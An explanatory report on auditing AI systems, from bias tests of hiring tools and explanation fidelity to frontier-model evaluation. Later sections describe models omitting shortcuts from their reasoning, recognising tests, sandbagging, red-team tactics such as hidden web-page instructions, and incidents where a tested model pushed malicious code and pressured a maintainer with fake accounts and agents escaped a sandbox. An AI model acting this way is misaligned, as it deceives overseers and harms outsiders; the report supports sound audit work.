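New York bars auditors from using inferred demographic data. The ban avoids errors of inference but leaves gaps in the records, which employers may fill with test data of doubtful value. At least one audit in the collection used scores from a random-number generator, which will show roughly equal treatment whatever the real tool does. A better remedy is to ask applicants for their demographic information on a voluntary form, keep it from recruiters, and publish the range of audit results possible given the missing answers.

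### Equal error rates and calibration

Unlike selection rates, other measures of bias compare the tool's predictions with what happened afterwards. The best-known dispute about these measures concerned COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant much the same thing for both races. ProPublica's own figures gave this some support, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants rated as medium or high risk did reoffend.

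Each side had a reasonable definition of fairness. ProPublica wanted equal error rates, meaning that the false positive rate (FPR) and the true positive rate (TPR) are each the same for every group. The FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, and the TPR is the share of reoffenders whom it flags.

Northpointe's defence relied on a criterion close to calibration, meaning that people with the same score have the same chance of reoffending whatever their group. For a tool that either flags people or doesn't, the corresponding measure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend.

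A tool usually can't satisfy both definitions when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who reoffend. Call the base rate *p*. Out of everyone in a group, the share whom the tool flags correctly is *p* × TPR, and the share whom it flags wrongly is (1 − *p*) × FPR. The PPV is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

PPV = (*p* × TPR) ÷ [*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR]

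The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is therefore

(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV = [(1 − *p*) × FPR] ÷ (*p* × TPR)

and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in 2017. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, the first term differs, so their false positive rates must differ.

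A tool that predicts reoffending might have a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.7 and a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.6 for two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 300 people reoffend. The tool flags 180 of them, along with about 77 of the 700 who don't reoffend, for a false positive rate of 11%. In the second group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 300 of them, along with about 129 of the 500 who don't, for a false positive rate of 26%. About 70% of the people flagged in each group reoffend, but people who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in the second group.

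The Broward County figures fit this pattern. About 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Among those who reoffended, COMPAS had flagged 72% of the Black defendants and 52% of the white defendants. From these figures, the formula gives false positive rates of about 44% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, almost exactly what ProPublica found.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes. Otherwise, the designers have to accept a difference between the groups on at least one measure. In the example with two groups of 1,000, they could lower the second group's false positive rate to 11% and keep the PPV at 0.7, but the tool would then catch only 26% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 60% of the first group's. Statistical methods can't remove this choice, so the audit criteria should include it, with reasons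 that weigh the harm of each kind of mistake.

The base rates may also be biased, because ProPublica and Northpointe could observe only recorded offences. If police record a larger share of the crimes that Black people commit, the measured base rates will differ between groups even where behaviour doesn't. A tool can be perfectly calibrated to those records and still reflect their bias.

Hiring adds another difficulty because the employer never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have performed. For the ranking tool, a "positive" might be a prediction that an applicant would do the job well, and the most serious error for applicants would be rejecting someone who would have done so. The employer can use its hires' performance to estimate the PPV for that group, but it can't calculate either error rate for the whole pool. One solution is to interview a random sample of applicants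 who scored below the threshold, to check whether the tool is missing good candidates. Without a check like this, a bias audit in hiring has to rely mostly on selection rates.

### Changing only the name

Auditors can also test software with pairs of résumés that differ only in a group cue, such as the name. These paired tests are like those used in housing, and software can process thousands of pairs in an afternoon.

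The largest recent example is *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which tested 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The study used 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the US. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

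GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs. It favoured the white name in 953 of these and the Black name in 443. Dividing the difference of 510 by the total number of pairs gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Only the pairs with different answers can show a preference, and McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired data, checks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would, which they clearly did here.

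None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant racial or gender gap. Gao and colleagues think developers' later rounds of training explain the reversal. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their study included only one model from the older generation.

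Keita and colleagues found a gender difference in the opposite direction. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and had five language models estimate a salary for each version. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether the prompt described the model as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Differences by race were less consistent.

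The male versions also used words such as "decisive", and the female versions words such as "empathetic", so the gap might have come from the wording. The researchers therefore varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns, on 300 résumés with four models. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the whole gap. An auditor who changed everything at once would have attributed the gap entirely to gender, even though part of it came from the wording.

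Findings from 2025 are also mixed. In a study by An and colleagues, described by Keita and colleagues, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. In another study, Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, favouring Black and female candidates, after they added realistic context to the prompts.

The disagreements probably have several causes, since these studies used different models, prompts, cues and outputs. A model might well favour women for a phone interview and still suggest a lower salary for them. An auditor can therefore infer little about a hiring tool from a published result about the language model it is built on. The test has to use the tool's own prompt, the jobs it will screen for and the output that recruiters see. It may also need to vary the job advertisement, as *Linguistic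 Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) does by switching between stereotypically masculine and feminine vocabulary.

Language models can give different answers to the same request, so in any paired test the auditor should send some identical résumés twice to measure how much the score varies by chance. Names carry information about education, income and citizenship as well as race, so the auditor also needs many names per group. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names for each group.

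How large a gap looks also depends on how many applicants are selected overall. The 50% advantage for white-sounding names in the 2004 résumé study was a gap of only about 3.2 percentage points, because employers called back so few applicants. A gap that size would barely change the impact ratio for a tool that advances most people.

A paired test can also miss serious bias. Suppose the ranking tool marks down career breaks, which more women than men have taken. Both versions of a résumé contain the same break, so changing the name makes no difference and the tool looks fair. Comparing selection rates for real male and female applicants would reveal the gap, so an auditor with access to both kinds of evidence should use both.

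### Finding the cause and testing the repair

The gap may come only from combining different kinds of job, and this is the first explanation to rule out. Suppose an employer advances 10% of applicants for engineering jobs and 50% for clerical jobs, with no difference between men and women in either. If 100 men and 200 women apply for engineering, and 300 men and 100 women apply for clerical work, then 40% of all the men advance but only 23% of the women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.58 overall, though it is 1.0 for each job. Pooling can also hide a gap that exists within each job. New York lets auditors combine records from different employers and different kinds of job, and for 62% of the published audits Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which jobs the tool had screened for.

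If the gap persists within each job, the auditor can look at each stage of selection: the application form, the model, the threshold and the recruiters. The EEOC guidelines recommend this when the whole process has an adverse impact. When it doesn't, federal agencies will usually leave the separate stages alone under the guidelines' "bottom line" approach. That may suit an enforcement agency with limited staff, but it is a bad guide for auditing the tool, because recruiters might be making up for the tool's bias without realising it and could stop at any time.

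The auditor can remove or alter one of the model's inputs at a time and score the same applicants again. If the gap between men and women nearly closes when the model ignores career breaks, those breaks are the likely cause. The employer then has to decide whether career breaks predict anything about the job. Under the guidelines, an employer can defend a method with an adverse impact by showing that it is valid, for instance that its scores correlate with important parts of job performance. The employer should also look for an equally valid method with less adverse impact.

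After a model is repaired, the auditor should test it again on applicants whose records were not used to design the repair. The auditor should repeat the comparisons for every group, since a change that helps women overall might hurt older women or Black men. The new test should also use at least as much data as the first, because a gap found among 700 applicants may not be statistically significant among 70, even if the repair did nothing.

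Anti-bias instructions warrant particular caution, because the simple prompts that Karvonen and Marks tested stopped working once they added realistic context. Updates are also a reason to retest. In Gao and colleagues' results, OpenAI's models went from favouring white names by 2.12 points to favouring Black names by 0.61 points, and then to no significant gap. An employer's bias problem could therefore change because its provider switched models.

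Repeated testing also lets a provider try many versions or samples and publish the most flattering result, which Gerchick and colleagues call "discrimination-hacking". An auditor can best guard against this by recording every run, including the failures, and stating the number of runs in the report.

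## Testing transparency and accountability, and reporting the result

A hiring tool can pass every bias test even though its documents describe an older version and nobody at the company has the authority to switch it off. Auditors therefore test transparency and accountability separately from bias. Verma and colleagues distinguish transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, from explainability, which is making how it works understandable to people. They argue that an auditor can still examine a system that lacks both if the organisation has kept good records. Many organisations have not, so it is sensible for an auditor to start by checking the records.

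### Checking documents against the running system

A provider's documents often describe the system as its developers originally designed it, before several updates. The auditor therefore picks out the statements that matter and checks each one against the current system. If the provider of the ranking tool writes that the model ignores applicants' addresses, the auditor can submit résumés that differ only in the address and compare the scores. If the manual gives the threshold as 70, the auditor checks that figure against the live settings.

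An auditor also needs to check that the live tool is the version the provider tested. An auditor with access to the model file can compute its hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the tested version. Without the file, the auditor can repeat some of the provider's published tests through ordinary queries. Different results suggest that the documents no longer match the live tool.

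These checks start from the documents, so they can't reveal what the provider left out. The auditor should also start from the running system, for example by listing every field that the application form sends to the model. If the form sends the distance from the applicant's home to the office and no document mentions it, the auditor has found an omission. The auditor should look especially closely at data that the provider bought from another company, because Verma and colleagues report that poor documentation often hides faults in how such data was labelled. The EU's AI Act will require detailed technical documentation for high-risk systems, which should at least give auditors more to check.

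### Reconstructing one past decision

An applicant complains that the tool rejected her on 3 March. To find out what happened, the auditor works through the records in order:

1. Find the log entry for the decision, with the score, the threshold in force that day and the version of the model.
2. Recover the input exactly as the model received it. The résumé alone isn't enough, because other software turned it into data fields first and may have misread a date.
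3. Load the same version of the model with the same settings, and score the input again.
4. Compare the new score with the logged one, then trace who saw the result, whether anyone changed it and what the employer told the applicant.

If the log shows a score of 60 and the rerun also gives 60, the record of the score is probably complete. If the rerun gives 74, something is missing from the record. The provider may have updated the model without changing the version number, or the software that reads résumés may have changed. If the tool uses a language model, whose answers can vary, the auditor should repeat the request many times and check whether 60 is a typical result.

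Auditors often cannot reconstruct a decision because, for example, the provider has retired the old model or the employer has deleted the application to comply with its privacy policy. An employer can prepare by requiring the provider to keep old versions of the model and by setting the same retention period for logs, inputs and models. The auditor should choose which decisions to reconstruct and include some that nobody complained about.

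### Two ways to explain a score

A successful reconstruction confirms that the tool gave the applicant a score of 60, but it does not explain why. Lenders often have to give reasons when they refuse credit, and rejected job applicants may want reasons too. One common method of explaining a score is feature attribution, which divides the score among the inputs that produced it. Another is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision.

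Suppose the applicant took a career break and lacks a certificate. The auditor scores four versions of her application, using "no break" and "has the certificate" as the reference values:

| Career break | Certificate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 76 |
| Yes | Yes | 68 |
| No | No | 72 |
| Yes | No | 60 |

Her score is 16 points below the reference score of 76. The break lowers her score by 8 points if she has the certificate and by 12 if she doesn't. The Shapley value, a popular form of attribution, averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features could change. The break therefore gets −10. The missing certificate lowers her score by 4 points without the break and by 8 with it, so it gets −6. The two values add up to the full gap of −16. With many features, the number of combinations is so large that software has to estimate the averages from a sample.

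The attributions depend on the reference. If the reference applicant had also taken a career break, the reference score would be 68, the break would get 0 and the certificate would get −8. Both sets of attributions are correct for the reference they use, but the second could mislead the applicant badly, because getting the certificate would raise her score only to 68, still below the threshold of 70. A counterfactual explanation would show that without the break she would have scored 72 and passed. She can't undo the break, so this explanation is more useful to a lawyer than to her.

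*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys 105 works and concludes that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. It cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both methods rank the features in the same order. An auditor who receives a list of "top reasons" should therefore ask which method and which reference produced it.

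### Does the explanation match the model?

An explanation has fidelity if it reflects what the model actually does. The simplest test is to change the factor that the explanation cites and see whether the output changes as predicted. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity, which averages the squared difference between the predicted and actual changes:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

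In the example, the first explanation predicts that removing the break would add 10 points and that the certificate would add 6. The actual increases are 12 and 8. Each error is 2 points, so the infidelity for these two changes is 4. The explanation with the other reference predicts 0 and 8, so its infidelity is (12² + 0²) ÷ 2, or 72. The test can't show which reference is right in general, but it does identify an explanation that fails to answer the question an applicant is likely to ask.

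With more features, auditors can use a deletion test. They remove features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and compare the change in the output with the change from removing features in random order. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applied this test to 30 sales series. Removing points in the explanation's order changed the forecast much faster than removing them at random. The explanation's order also beat random order in the reverse test, which starts with every point hidden and restores the highest-ranked points first. *TabSHAP* (2026) used deletion on language models that make predictions from tables written out as text, removing one field at a time and tracking the model's confidence in its original answer.

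Beating random order is a low standard, and the result depends on how the auditor "removes" a feature. If the auditor blanks out the years of experience, the ranking tool might treat the applicant as having none. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that changing the replacement value can change which explanation method scores best. Auditors can reduce the problem by using realistic values from other applicants and repeating the test with several of them. Researchers sometimes retrain the model without the supposedly important features instead, but this takes a lot of computation and tests a new model rather than the one that rejected the applicant.

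The auditor should also test whether explanations are stable, meaning that small, irrelevant changes to the input don't change the explanation. If swapping two bullet points moves the score from 60 to 61 but changes the main reason from the career break to the certificate, neither reason is much use to the applicant. Stability is useful only if the explanations are also faithful, because software that cited "lack of experience" in every case would be perfectly stable.

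An auditor with access to the model's internals can replace its weights with random numbers. The explanations should then change drastically, because this erases what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey report that two well-known methods for explaining image models, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed this check. They also cite research showing that an adversary can make an explanation show almost anything while barely changing the prediction. An auditor should therefore generate the explanations independently where possible, and shouldn't count a recruiter's opinion that they look sensible as evidence of fidelity.

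### What a language model leaves out of its reasoning

If the ranking tool uses a language model, the model may write out its reasoning before giving a score. This text can omit what led to the score, even though it reads like an explanation.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models for such omissions in decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. For each task, another language model read 30 applications and proposed factors that might affect the decisions. The researchers then created two versions of each test application, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. They flagged a factor as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

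Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, describing the debt-to-income ratio as a serious concern, and approved the other, reasoning that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In the hiring task, the model QwQ-32B favoured applicants with better Spanish by 4 points, also mostly without citing their Spanish.

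These effects are small, and the 95% confidence interval included zero for about a third of the hidden influences. Models also cited many influential factors openly. By contrast, *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that language models virtually never mention the effect of ethnicity or gender when they evaluate résumés. Part of the difference may come from how mentions were counted, because Arcuschin and colleagues included even remarks that something was "not a factor".

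Training can make a model more likely to take shortcuts without mentioning them in its written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn a good grade without properly doing the task. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, described a run in which training acted directly on a model's reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so training directly on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

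This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems. Even so, an auditor should ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised the reasoning during training. The reasoning can still suggest what to test. If it includes "the career gap is a concern", for example, the auditor can test whether career gaps affect the decisions. But a factor's absence from the reasoning is only weak evidence that it had no effect. To find out, the auditor needs to change the factor and compare the decisions.

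### Who approved the system, and who can stop it

Accountability means that identifiable people have to answer for the system and have the power to change it. An auditor can test this by picking a real event, such as the tool's last update, and working backwards. This gives better evidence than an organisation chart, because people leave and responsibilities move. The deployment log should show when the update went live, and the approval record should show who approved it and which test results they had seen. The control has failed if the approval is dated after the release, or if it came from the engineer who wrote the update and the company's rules require a second person.

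The auditor can then ask the approver whether they have ever refused an update. Someone who has approved 80 in a row may have had excellent engineers, or may have had no time to read the test results. The auditor can check monitoring in a similar way, by finding an alert in the records and following what happened to it. For example, if the share of women above the threshold fell sharply in June, the auditor can find out whether anyone noticed and how long they took to act.

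The best way to test whether the responsible person can stop the system is a drill. At an agreed time, the auditor asks that person to take the system out of service and measures how long it takes. The employer may discover that only the provider can restore an earlier version, or that the only manager with the password is on holiday. The employer also needs to be able to handle applications while the system is off, because otherwise managers will hesitate to stop it in an emergency.

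### Testing human oversight

Companies often reassure job applicants that a person makes the final decision. The usual measure of human oversight is the override rate, the share of the tool's recommendations that recruiters reverse. The rate is hard to interpret because it can be low when the tool is nearly always right or when nobody checks its recommendations, and high when recruiters are careful or when they ignore the tool.

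Planted errors help the auditor tell these possibilities apart. The auditor adds invented applications with deliberately wrong recommendations, such as a well-qualified accountant whom the tool appears to rate at 20 for an accounting job, and counts how many the recruiters correct. If they correct 12 of 40, the detection rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%, which is poor oversight however good the tool may be. The auditor also needs to include invented applications with correct recommendations, because a recruiter who reversed every recommendation would catch every planted error.

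Planted errors have to resemble real ones. Recruiters will spot an absurd score more easily than a plausible one, and they will look harder if errors are unusually frequent or if they know a test is under way. Managers can tell staff that such tests happen occasionally without giving the dates. The invented applications must not take interview places from real people, so someone has to remove them before the employer acts on the results.

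The ranking tool has a more basic problem, which is that recruiters never see applicants below the threshold and so can't reverse those rejections. An override rate based only on the cases they see leaves out the people most likely to be harmed by a mistake. The auditor should therefore plant strong applications below the threshold as well. If nobody reads even a sample of the rejections, the detection rate for those applications will be zero, and the employer can't truthfully claim that a person reviews every decision.

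### How many records to sample

A control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch mistakes, such as a second person's approval of every model change. Auditors usually check a sample of the records rather than all of them. If an auditor samples 25 changes at random and finds a proper approval for each, the control may still fail sometimes, because the sample could have missed the failures by chance.

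If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding no failures in *n* records is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the sample can't rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 25 records, the upper limit is about 11%. The table gives the limit for larger samples and for samples in which the auditor finds one failure.

| Records sampled | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
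|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

If a sample contains no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. An auditor who wants to rule out a failure rate above 5% therefore needs about 60 records without a failure. If one of the 60 fails, the auditor has to draw a larger sample or report a weaker conclusion. The right limit depends on the harm a failure could cause. One missed approval in 20 might be tolerable for changes to the layout of the recruiters' screen, but probably not for changes to the model.

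The formula assumes a random sample from a large number of records. If the provider made only 30 changes all year, a clean sample of 25 would leave five unchecked, and the auditor might as well examine those too. The list the auditor samples from also has to be complete. A list of approved changes omits any change released without approval, so the auditor should sample from the deployment log instead. Even if every sampled change has the required signatures, they don't establish that the signers read what they approved.

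### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Some providers will answer questions about accountability by producing a certificate, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001. This is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation governs the AI it develops, provides or uses. To certify the provider of the ranking tool, an outside body would check, for example, that the provider assesses its risks, assigns responsibilities and corrects the problems it finds.

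The certificate is evidence about the organisation. It does not mean that the certifier measured the ranking tool's accuracy or compared its selection rates for men and women, and a well-run company can still produce a biased model. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts the standard's focus on organisational practices with the EU AI Act's focus on individual systems. BSI, which sells certification, acknowledges that the standard does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation. The certificate may also cover a different department or product, so an employer should check the scope printed on it.

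ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), published in July 2025, sets requirements for certifiers. It adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) barred certifiers from advising their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out those clients' internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". Many AI audit firms, by contrast, advise and audit the same customers.

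The draft also required the certifier's team to know the client's technology and line of business, though no single member needed all the skills. A team that understands image recognition in hospitals may know little about ranking résumés. Certifiers had to carry insurance or equivalent cover in proportion to their clients' revenue. An annex set out how to calculate the time an audit needs, which makes it harder for certifiers to win business by promising unrealistically quick audits. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, check that certifiers follow the rules.

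A certificate can still save an auditor some work. ISO/IEC 42006 allows product certifiers to take an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into account to avoid repeating checks. For the ranking tool, the auditor might accept the certificate as evidence that the provider has a procedure for approving changes. The auditor would then sample changes to see whether staff follow the procedure, and test the model separately.

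### Grading the findings

An audit finding should state the criterion, the evidence that the system or organisation failed to meet it, the likely cause and the consequences. "Oversight needs improvement" is too vague to act on. A more useful finding would be that the company promises a human review of every rejection, but recruiters opened none of the 60 rejected applications that the auditor sampled, because the recruiters' screen doesn't display rejected applications.

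The auditor then grades each finding, usually by the severity of the harm, the number of people affected and the likelihood that the problem will recur. Auditors of management systems distinguish major nonconformities, which cast doubt on whether the system can achieve its purpose, from minor ones. Several minor failures of the same requirement can together count as a major one. The company has to correct a major nonconformity before it gets a certificate, but it needs only an acceptable plan for correcting a minor one. The auditor should not average the grades, because good documentation does not make up for a fault that caused the tool to reject an applicant.

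### Levels of assurance and kinds of opinion

Accountants have standard terms for how confident they are in a conclusion. Under an international standard called ISAE 3000, they also use these terms for subjects outside finance. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, though not a guarantee. The auditor gathers enough evidence to state the conclusion positively, for example that the ranking tool met the criteria in all material respects. "Material" means important enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the report.

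Limited assurance takes less work than reasonable assurance and supports a weaker conclusion, typically that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the tool failed the criteria. To give reasonable assurance on the tool's impact ratios, an auditor might recalculate them from the original records and test the controls over those records. For limited assurance, interviewing staff and checking that the provider's figures are plausible might be enough. Readers can easily mistake the weaker conclusion for a finding that the tool met the criteria, so the level of assurance belongs on the first page.

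If all is well, the auditor gives an unqualified opinion. Otherwise, the opinion depends on the kind of problem and how far it spreads:

| Problem | Material, but limited in extent | Material and widespread |
|---|---|---|
| The system failed the criteria | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A qualified opinion usually contains the words "except for". The auditor might conclude that the tool met the criteria except for applications in Spanish, where the software misread the dates of previous jobs. If the tool failed for most jobs and languages, the opinion would be adverse. If the provider had deleted the logs needed to judge the tool, the auditor would disclaim an opinion. Many published AI audits contain only numbers and no opinion, so readers have to decide for themselves whether the result is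 acceptable.

### Publication and follow-up

Before publication, the auditor normally shows the draft to the company, which can correct factual errors and add a written response but shouldn't be able to change the auditor's opinion or publish only the favourable findings. The public version should name the system, its version, the dates, the criteria, the level of assurance, who paid, and any access the company refused. Some details have to stay private, such as applicants' records or instructions for tricking the tool into giving a high score. The auditor can put these in a confidential annex, as long as the public version mentions the annex and includes every serious finding.

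Each finding then needs an owner, a deadline and a test to show whether the repair worked. If recruiters caught only 30% of the planted errors and then took a new training course, the auditor has to plant new errors and count how many they catch before closing the finding. Certification includes some of this follow-up, with surveillance audits at least once a year and a full renewal every three years, but a provider may update its model every few weeks. The auditor should therefore list in the report the changes that would require a new test, such as a different language model, a different threshold or use for a new kind of job.

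## Auditing general-purpose models

The ranking tool does one job, so an auditor can define a favourable outcome and count who gets it. If the provider built the tool on a large language model, that model can also write software, answer medical questions and operate a web browser, and other companies may use it in ways its developer did not consider. No auditor can test every use. As Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a model acquires its abilities in training and they carry over to every system built on it, so they may not be visible in any single application. An auditor of the ranking tool would not learn whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon.

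Auditors of general-purpose models start with a possible harm rather than a specific use. They ask whether the model could cause that harm and whether the developer's safeguards would prevent it. Most of the new rules apply only to "frontier" models, the most capable ones, and mainly concern catastrophes.

### From a harm to a measurement

An auditor has to narrow a broad harm such as "cyberattacks" to a claim that can be tested, for example that the model lets a person with no training break into a company's network. Before the test, the auditor sets a threshold, such as the model completing at least half of 50 practice break-ins on its own. This threshold is partly a guess, because real networks may be better or worse defended than the practice ones. A slower but more direct method is an uplift trial, in which one group of volunteers uses the model, another has only a search engine, and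 the auditor compares how far each group gets.

The next step is elicitation, drawing out the model's full ability. In an ordinary chat, the model might refuse most of the tasks and complete only 10% of them. With a command line, some advice on planning and its safety filters switched off, the same model might complete 60%. A low score may just mean that the auditor didn't try hard enough, so the auditor should report how much time and computing power they used. Someone who stole the model's weights could run it without guardrails. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing versions without guardrails to find out the worst that could happen if the guardrails failed.

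A language model's results vary from one attempt to the next, so the auditor repeats each task. If a model succeeds at a break-in on 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The 64% figure matters more if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the 5% figure matters more if a single failure would set off an alarm.

More runs can't make up for too few tasks. Suppose the auditor runs each of the 50 break-ins ten times, and the model succeeds in 60% of the 500 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 56% to 64%, which is above the 50% threshold. But the model might always succeed at 30 of the tasks and always fail at the other 20. The repeats would then add no information about how it would do on new tasks, so the interval should be calculated from 50 results instead of 500. That gives about 46% to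 74%, which includes the threshold, so the auditor can't be confident that the model has crossed it. For a dangerous ability, it seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the developer and act as if the model has crossed the threshold unless the whole interval is below it.

### Benchmarks and red teams

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed method of scoring. Benchmarks are cheap to run and allow comparisons between models. But a model's score may partly reflect memorized answers if the questions were in its training data. A model that answers exam questions about virology may also be little help in a laboratory.

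Auditors can protect a benchmark by keeping it private, but they must then run it on the developer's model without the developer seeing the questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure test environments that hide the test from the developer and the model's inner workings from the auditor. The non-profit OpenMined has tried one with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, but so far only on small models that no customer uses.

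Red-teaming is an attempt to provoke failures, including ones that nobody has thought to put in a benchmark. Testers might disguise a dangerous request as fiction, or hide instructions in a web page that the model will read. One successful attack proves that the model can fail, but a lack of successes is much weaker evidence of safety. As with sampled records, 300 clean attempts can't rule out a failure rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. Real attackers also share whatever works, so a red team should report how long its best testers took to get past the safeguards, as well as how often they succeeded.

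The two methods work well together. Once a red team finds a failure, the auditor can write many variants of it to measure how common it is. The variants also serve as a test of the developer's fix.

### When the model recognises a test

A model may recognise a test from clues such as an invented company name or unusually tidy files. If it then behaves better than it would in real use, the result is misleading. A model may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

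Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of real cases of a certain kind, but in only 1% of the tests it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, the auditor will measure a rate of 5.5%. If the next version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 1.9%. The new version looks almost three times as safe, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

The auditor can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may detect a test without writing about it. Access to the model's internals may help. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. The auditor can also make the test more realistic by using real software and a live internet connection, but this can put outsiders at risk.

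### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with the model's cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems and people in ten test runs.

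To find out why a model attacked, testers can rerun the scenario with one detail changed, for example by telling the model that the target is a real, unrelated person. If the model attacks just as often, it probably wasn't attacking because it believed the target was fictional. Asking the model whether the attack would be harmful is a poor substitute, because it might answer yes and attack anyway. If a newer model attacked less often but stated more often that it was in a test, testers couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

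Goyal and colleagues describe another case, in which OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Elicitation often requires testers to switch off a model's own safeguards, so the test environment has to provide replacements. The safest option is a closed network with copies of the websites and software the model needs. If a live connection is essential, the testers can restrict it to a short list of addresses and prevent the model from creating accounts or posting anything. Someone with the power to stop the run should watch it, and the testers need a plan for warning outsiders quickly if something goes wrong.

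These precautions can also make a test easier to recognise. An auditor might start with the most realistic copy available inside a closed network, and go online only if the closed test leaves an important question unanswered.

### Checking the developer's claims and practices

Testing one model misses much of what makes its developer's work safe or dangerous. Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing", in which outsiders with secure access to confidential information verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest.

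An auditor might approve a company's main product and miss an internal model with fewer restrictions. After the audit, the company might relax a filter, or connect the model to tools that let it carry out a long series of actions when the auditor had tested only single replies. The company might also leave its stored model weights poorly protected, even if its public service is secure. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

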